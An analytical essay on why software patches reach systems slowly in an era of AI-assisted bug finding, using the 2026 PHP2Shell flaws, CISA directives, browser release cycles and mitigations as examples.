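*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts date from 17 October, before the patch, and that mass activity began shortly after its release. Whittaker suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. But the feared wave of break-ins didn't follow. Joviane Jardim, of the security firm Detectify, had expected most attackers to need less than an hour to build an exploit with AI. On the day of the release, another firm, watchTowr, was seeing attempts with AI-written tools, but none had worked.

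Whittaker, writing nine days after the patch, credits the embargo and some luck, in that the flaws were hard to exploit. The filters and shutdowns probably helped too, but we have no good way to separate their effects. Millions of websites and servers were still unpatched when Whittaker wrote.

Two days after the October patch, another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code became public without a fix. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the update meant to close it was due on 19 November, 27 days after the disclosure. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the project patched seven critical flaws that day, including a gap that the first PHP2Shell fix, released on 21 October, had left open.

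### Maintainers with more reports than time

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, it published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or didn't describe a vulnerability (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). So about one report in eight led to a CVE. The share of useful reports was probably somewhat higher, because several people may report the same flaw and some of the closed reports pointed to ordinary bugs worth fixing.

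Daubois, who works on the team, says that AI has made reports much easier to write but no easier to read. When the team receives raw AI output about a crash that doesn't reproduce, it spends as long ruling it out as it would confirming a real flaw. If that holds for the rest of the queue, most of the team's checking time goes to reports that never lead to a CVE.

The team published 15 CVEs in 105 days, or about one a week. If a lead in bug-finding produced 50 real flaws in PHP, the team would need almost a year to work through them at that pace, and would finish about one during a seven-day lead.

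The team is short of people. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, is its only full-time staff member, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The foundation also has 14 contractors, most of them part time, and the number of proposed code changes has nearly doubled in a year without similar growth in contributors, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026). The foundation added Daubois in July to work on security reports and another developer in September.

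New staff can start sorting reports fairly quickly, but they are less help with flaws like the one behind PHP2Shell, because only a few developers know PHP's core well enough to fix them safely. For such flaws, changing how the team makes decisions may help more than hiring. The security team has begun moving from consensus to majority decisions, a change that would have cost nothing in 2024.

The PHP team also uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI tool available only to approved defenders, to check whether a reported attack works and to group reports that share a cause. A person still decides every case, sets the severity, and writes or reviews every patch. PHP issues its own CVE numbers. Many other projects get theirs through GitHub, which hosts their code, and some reports there now wait weeks for review.

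Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This leaves users no worse off if the maintainers couldn't have fixed the extra flaws anyway, and it saves the maintainers some sorting. It is a bad idea if a dangerous flaw waits behind trivial ones, so the sender has to rank the reports first, and Claude's severity ratings are too crude for that.

### Vendors and their release calendars

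Commercial vendors can usually pay people to write fixes, but many release patches on fixed dates. Microsoft publishes most of its patches once a month, though it can release an urgent one sooner. A fix that is ready on a random day waits an average of about 15 days for the next monthly release. Finishing it a week earlier helps customers only if a release date falls in that week, which happens about 23% of the time. When one does, customers get the patch a month sooner.

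The releases are also growing. Krebs reported that Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. Reading about each one for five minutes would take an administrator about 117 hours, almost three working weeks. Customers install the whole bundle instead, which saves effort but makes it more likely that something will break. Suppose one fix in a thousand causes trouble for a given customer. A release with 100 fixes that affect this customer then has about a 10% chance of causing trouble, and one with 500 has about a 39% chance. Customers who expect trouble will test for longer before installing.

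Many fixes also have to pass through other companies' products. PHP runs inside hosting control panels and some devices as well as on ordinary web servers. If a device maker ships updates every three months, its customers wait another 45 days on average after the PHP release, plus the time the maker needs to test the change.

An embargo lets these companies prepare at the same time instead of one after another. Ubuntu released its updated PHP packages on the day of the announcement, whereas Linux distributions took about a month to ship the fix for Copy Fail. But each extra company is another possible leak. If every company that receives the patch has a 1% chance of leaking it, a group of 20 has an 82% chance of keeping it secret and a group of 100 has a 37% chance. PHP's embargo lasted more than two months, but a video published by mistake and an early release broke it on the last day.

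### Operators who wait

Many organisations require approval for each change and install changes only during set maintenance windows. If approvals happen weekly and the window comes once a month, a released patch waits about 19 days on average before it is installed. Patching half of the machines in the Qualys data took about three weeks, so these waits alone could account for much of that delay. If so, an emergency procedure that skips both waits would shorten the delay more than a better scanner would.

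Waiting to patch can also be a reasonable bet. Suppose restarting a shop's server to install a patch costs $5,000 in lost sales, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. If the chance of a successful attack through the flaw before the next quiet weekend is 0.1%, waiting costs $1,000 on average, which is less than restarting now. If AI makes such attacks ten times as likely, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and restarting now is cheaper. European governments made much the same choice in October, when they accepted a guaranteed outage because an attack seemed close.

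Murphy and Stone use this kind of reasoning in their argument about trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and struggle to apply patches quickly. In the UK survey, only 32% of businesses had a two-week update policy, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Firms neglect security partly out of inertia and partly because they guess that attackers won't bother with a small or unprofitable target. They tend to raise their spending sharply only after a breach. Murphy and Stone think cheap AI-driven attacks will make that guess wrong.

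Companies are also likely to patch too little because they are rarely liable for the harm to customers whose email addresses or card numbers are stolen. In the shop example, if $600,000 of the $1 million loss falls on other people, an owner who considers only the shop's own losses will wait to patch until the chance of attack passes 1.25%, rather than 0.5%. A longer lead in bug-finding doesn't change either threshold, but fines or liability would lower the owner's.

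Operators can't patch a machine they have forgotten about. Jardim told Greig that an organisation that knows where all its PHP runs faces "an afternoon of updates". The risk is an old marketing site or a device that nobody remembers, and many organisations learn about such a server only when an attacker finds it. Attackers can search the whole internet for servers that announce their PHP version, so they may have a better list than the owner. An organisation can make an inventory at any time, before it knows of any flaw, so this is one of the few preparations that would turn a few days' warning into protection.

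After installing a patch, operators have to restart the software. An ordinary Linux kernel patch takes effect only when the machine reboots, while a PHP patch needs only a restart of the web server, which takes seconds. Restarting is harder when everyone depends on one machine. If a company has a single firewall, rebooting it cuts off the whole office, which is probably part of why owners take months to patch network appliances. A second firewall that takes over during the restart would shorten the wait more than any change to the patch.

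### Systems that will never get the patch

The PHP project released the October patch only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and no longer updates older ones. VirusTotal, a Google service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, according to Greig. At least 758,000 of them reported a version past its end of support, while 85,000 ran the newest releases available before the emergency patch. Many servers don't report a version, so there could be far more outdated ones. Cisco Talos researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

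On that estimate, no lead, however long, could protect more than half of the systems. If the patch had come out 30 days before attackers were ready, and the half that could be protected had installed it with a 43-day half-life, 19% of all systems would have been safe. The Talos estimate may be too high for this purpose, because some companies keep patching old versions of PHP themselves.

Old PHP versions disappear slowly from WordPress sites. Just after PHP 7.4 lost official support in 2022, close to nine in ten WordPress sites were running an unsupported version, according to Greenough's *WordPress PHP Versions 2026*. By 28 November 2026 the share had fallen to 31%, halving about every 2.6 years on average. Sites that ran 7.4 or older must have upgraded a little faster than that, because more versions lost support in the meantime. The share is about to rise, because another 22% of WordPress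 sites run PHP 8.2, whose support ends on 31 December 2026.

Owners of embedded systems have even less control. A company that buys a device with PHP inside usually can't replace the PHP on its own and has to wait for the manufacturer. In factories and hospitals, the manufacturer typically has to test a patch with its own equipment first, since a faulty update to a pump or a control system can hurt people. The owner then has to wait until the machine can be stopped. A power station may have a planned shutdown only once a year, so a patch that arrives a week after the shutdown waits most of a year for the next one. Getting the patch a week earlier could avoid that wait, but this would be rare, since only about one plant in 50 would have its shutdown in that week.

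Isolating these systems from the internet is usually quicker than patching them. For products that nobody supports any more, it's the only measure until the owner replaces them.

### The slowest job for each kind of system

The table lists kinds of system from shortest to longest delay, judging by durations researchers have measured and, for the last two rows, by how the systems work.

| Kind of system | Slowest job | What would shorten it most | Would a few more days of lead help? | Would AI-written patches help? |
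|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browsers and cloud services | Fixing and releasing | More staff and better tools | Yes | Yes, a lot |
| Company desktops and laptops | Testing, and waiting for a monthly release | Better tools for staged updates | A little | A little |
| Volunteer open-source projects | Confirming and fixing | More staff | Rarely | Yes, if somebody can review them |
| Business servers | Approval and installing | Emergency procedures, then more staff | No | No |
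| Network appliances | Restarting | A spare device | No | No |
| Industrial and medical equipment | The manufacturer's testing, then a planned stop | Isolation, then replacement | Rarely | Barely |
| Unsupported products | Fixing, because nobody does it | Replacement | No | Possibly, for open-source software |

AI-written patches help most where one company reviews, releases and installs them, as the firms that tried Claude Security in May did. The PHP team already had several candidate fixes in 2024, so another one written by an AI would have given them more to argue about. An AI might have settled the argument by testing every candidate against hundreds of popular extensions, which people had found too much work to coordinate. That would have been a better use of a strong model than searching for more flaws.

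Once the team had chosen a fix, an instant patch could have saved at most the time people spent writing code. If that was ten of the 71 days, the release would still have taken 61. Several experts worked on the flaw for ten weeks, and the October patch still left a gap. A patch that a model writes in a minute would need at least as much checking, by the same few developers.

Patching old versions of PHP is a more promising use. Their source code is public and a correct fix for newer versions exists, so a model would mainly have to adapt that fix and test the result. Somebody would have to publish the patched version and take responsibility if it broke websites. It would reach sites whose owners want to update but depend on software that won't run on PHP 8.2, though not the servers Jardim worries about, where nobody has logged in for years.

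## Attempts to shorten the delay, and what they achieved

On company computers, business servers and network appliances, most of the delay comes after the patch exists. A lead of a few days can protect these systems only if installation also takes days. The US government has tried to speed up installation by setting deadlines, and software makers have tried by updating machines themselves.

### Deadlines for US agencies

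In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which started the KEV catalog and required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually within two or three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

Federal agencies still fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than other organisations did, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which used Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. If those rates held constant, the number of unpatched systems would halve about every six days at agencies and every 12 days elsewhere. If a patch came out a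 week before the attacks, agencies would protect a little over half of their systems and other organisations about a third.

That is the best case. Across all organisations and deadlines, only 40% of fixes came on time, and half of all detected cases of listed flaws were still open after 174 days. The median for flaws outside the catalog was 621 days, partly because the catalog contains more critical flaws.

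CISA's figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws that agencies left open for 45 days or more fell by 72%. The share fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but didn't have to obey the order. If the catalog and scanning alone would also have produced a 31% fall among agencies, the order removed nearly 60% of the long delays that would have remained. CISA was assessing its own program and didn't publish the starting levels, but Bitsight's outside data point the same way.

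The 2021 deadlines applied only once attackers were using a flaw. Flaws that defenders find first aren't in the catalog, so the deadlines do little to help defenders who have a lead in AI bug-finding.

### Three days, 14 days, 60 days

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The directive sets deadlines by four criteria:

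- whether strangers can reach the system over a public network
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog
- whether attackers can automate the whole attack
- whether a successful attack gives full control of the system or only partial control

The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Criteria met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in if the flaw is in the catalog and gives full control |
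| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and full control |
| Only the KEV catalog | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only full control, or none | The system's next major upgrade |

A flaw that nobody has attacked can now have a three-day deadline if it is on an exposed system, gives full control and can be exploited automatically. Defenders should look for those flaws first during a lead. If agencies met the deadline, a patch released three days before attackers were ready would protect all of their exposed systems. But if attackers used the patch to build an exploit in half a day, and agencies installed the patch at an even rate over the three days, only about 17% of systems would be patched in time.

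Agencies don't have to meet these deadlines until 7 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how often they will. The PHP flaws of October gave an early indication of the problems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported the order on 27 October. The Thursday deadline was eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first known attacks. Under the full rules, a three-day deadline would probably have applied to exposed PHP servers even before CISA listed the flaws.

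Agencies' ability to patch within three days depends partly on how many flaws qualify. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who co-wrote CISA's account of the first directive and used to run the catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. He may be right even if the 1% is typical, since an agency whose software has 10,000 new flaws a year would face about two such deadlines a week.

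CISA's Chris Butera said the agency chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because federal agencies should be able to meet it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, which also noted deep cuts to those agencies' budgets and staff. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would check that agencies assess risk properly when CISA has lost so many people. The directive also sets no deadline for the bottom group, and some systems go years without a major upgrade.

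The directive also requires agencies to identify and tag every system that outsiders can reach. This may help as much as the deadlines, because it should turn up some of the forgotten servers that otherwise never get a patch.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud companies to serve the government, will require them to follow its matching rules from 7 December and will revoke the certificates of those that still don't after 7 March 2027. Most of these companies had been scanning for flaws once a month, so a flaw that appeared at a random time would go undetected for 15 days on average, five times the shortest deadline.

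### Software that updates itself

Browser makers can shorten the delay without asking their users to do anything. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues tested had waited a median of 19 days for a release. In May 2026, Mozilla switched to weekly point releases, the small updates between major versions (Meehan 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). It had previously scheduled one point release in the middle of each four-week cycle, so a finished fix waited about a week on average for the next scheduled release. With weekly releases, the average wait is three and a half days.

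The change makes a week's lead somewhat more useful. It does little against attackers who can turn a fix in the public source code into an exploit within hours. Mozilla also kept its quality checks and staged rollout, which take time. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of the gap since the change.

In September Mozilla also cut the interval between major versions from four weeks to two. According to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), point releases will continue when needed but become less frequent. If Mozilla stopped them altogether, the average wait for a finished fix would go back up to a week.

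Google also moved Chrome to a two-week release cycle, which Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in March in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* gives the gap between a fix becoming public and reaching users as a reason for the change. Google still offers a slower channel for companies that can't manage a new version every two weeks, but it calls the two-week channel the most secure choice.

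Faster releases also increase the support workload. Mozilla gets about 30% more support questions in the ten days after each release. Those ten days used to be about a third of the release cycle and are now more than two-thirds of it, and Mozilla has warned that its volunteers could burn out.

On Windows, waiting for a restart adds to the delay. Windows Autopatch takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices but doesn't force a restart until day 11, so some machines have the patch for days without running it. Hotpatching avoids this by changing the program while it runs. Microsoft uses it for some urgent fixes, and its hotpatching service for business computers needs a restart in only four months of the year.

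If attackers need at least a week to build an exploit, Autopatch with hotpatching could protect close to 90% of devices by then. Without hotpatching, only the devices whose users had already restarted would be safe. If attackers have a model like Mythos Preview, hotpatching barely helps, because they could have exploits ready before Autopatch delivers the patch to any device. To protect devices in that case, Microsoft would have to shorten the rollout itself.

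### What a bad update can do

Companies roll out updates in stages because a faulty one can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that told its software which threats to look for. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

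CrowdStrike had sent the file to everybody at once because such files were meant to counter new threats quickly. If it had tried the file on 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 machines. A crash at startup shows up within minutes, so a rollout in a few stages of several hours each would catch it and still finish within a day. Other faults take longer to appear, and a patch that breaks the monthly payroll could get through even a seven-day rollout undetected.

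A bad update also slows later ones. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations do or don't patch, found that patches that cause unforeseen problems damage the reputation of patching in general. A software maker that saves three days on one rollout could lose weeks on the next if the update causes problems and customers then test everything for longer. It therefore makes sense to keep one-day rollouts for the few flaws that attackers are likely to use.

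### Mitigations that take hours

Mitigations are the strongest reason to think a lead of a few days helps defenders, because defenders can often write one long before a patch is ready and apply it without a restart. A company such as Cloudflare can also add a filter rule to its servers and protect every site behind them at once.

Suppose defenders have a seven-day lead, a rule takes half a day to write and the patch takes 14 days. The patch protects nobody before attackers catch up. If a provider applies the rule and the number of unprotected sites halves every day, the rule covers 99% of the provider's sites by then. If administrators have to apply it themselves and are as slow as they are with patches, the number of unprotected sites halves every 43 days and the rule covers only 10%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a provider applying the rule centrally.

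A filter rule blocks only the attacks its writer anticipated. In late September 2022 Microsoft published one for two flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already using. Researchers found a way round it within days, and Microsoft revised it several times before releasing the patch on 8 November. The hosting company Rackspace relied on the rule and delayed installing the patch because of reports that it caused login problems. In early December a ransomware group broke into Rackspace's Exchange service through another flaw, which the rule didn't cover but the patch would have fixed. Edwards found this flaw in about 6% of organisations, which met CISA's three-week deadline for fixing it about 9% of the time.

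Publishing a rule also gives attackers a clue, since the rule describes the requests to block. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found a flaw from a rough description, and a filter rule is usually more precise. A rule that stays on a provider's own servers reveals less, though attackers can send test requests to see which ones it blocks. Before a flaw is public, defenders may do best to write the rule early, share it with a few large providers and publish it only when the patch is ready or the flaw leaks. If the Linux distributions had prepared such a mitigation for Dirty Frag, administrators could have had it within hours of the embargo's collapse.

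Detection signatures, the patterns that security software looks for in files and network traffic, have similar weaknesses. Attackers can alter an exploit until it no longer matches, and AI models probably make this easier. But unlike patches and filter rules, signatures can also reveal machines that attackers broke into before defenders knew about the flaw.

Defenders can isolate a system without being able to recognise the attack. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, reports that agencies can meet CISA's three-day deadline by patching a system, disabling it or taking it off the internet. If nobody has attacked the flaw yet, taking the system off the internet can extend the patch deadline from three days to 60. If attackers already use the flaw, can automate the attack and gain full control, the deadline stays at three days even for a system that is off the internet, presumably because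 an intruder elsewhere in the network could still reach it.

Shutting a system down is the surest mitigation but also the most disruptive. Government sites could tolerate it during the PHP emergency because the patch was less than a day away. Few organisations could keep a service offline for the two weeks it might take to write a fix, so a shutdown works best when the fix is nearly finished.

### Flaws that never need a patch

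Preventing flaws avoids the deployment delay altogether. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. As Google began writing new Android code in these languages, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google didn't have to rewrite the old code, because new code tends to contain the most flaws.

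The same approach works for some other kinds of flaw. Goldstein and colleagues recommend parameterized queries, which keep a user's input separate from the commands a program sends to its database, so attackers can't insert their own. Neither method prevents the mistakes in a program's logic that language models are good at finding.

Hardening leaves flaws in place but makes them harder to exploit. For example, a hardware shadow stack keeps a protected copy of the addresses a program returns to after each task, and stops the program if the two copies differ. In tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, the usual defences stopped most of GPT-5.6's exploits. Users still have to install the hardened version, but they can do so years before anyone finds the next flaw. Some old devices will never get shadow stacks because they lack the necessary hardware.

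Checking code before release is the most direct use of a better bug-finder. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that it helps only if developers fix what they find before the product ships. If a scan finds 100 flaws and the team fixes 60, the other 40 are probably worse than average. Teams fix the easiest ones first, and the harder ones often involve the basic design, where a flaw tends to be more useful to an attacker. The list of unfixed flaws is also a tempting target for theft, because it saves attackers the search.

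Still, fixing a flaw takes the least work before release. Afterwards, developers have to adapt the fix to every supported version, schedule an update and persuade customers to install it. Sistany argues that this work limits how fast people fix flaws more than writing the patch does, but acknowledges that no published breakdown of the costs settles the question. The PHP developers' deadlock over how to fix their flaw partly supports the argument.

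Few rules force a company to fix a flaw that only it knows about. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn of a flaw within 24 hours, but only once attackers are exploiting it. The Act's repair requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. Sistany notes that even then, they will require a company to have a process for handling flaws, but not to fix a particular flaw before a particular release.
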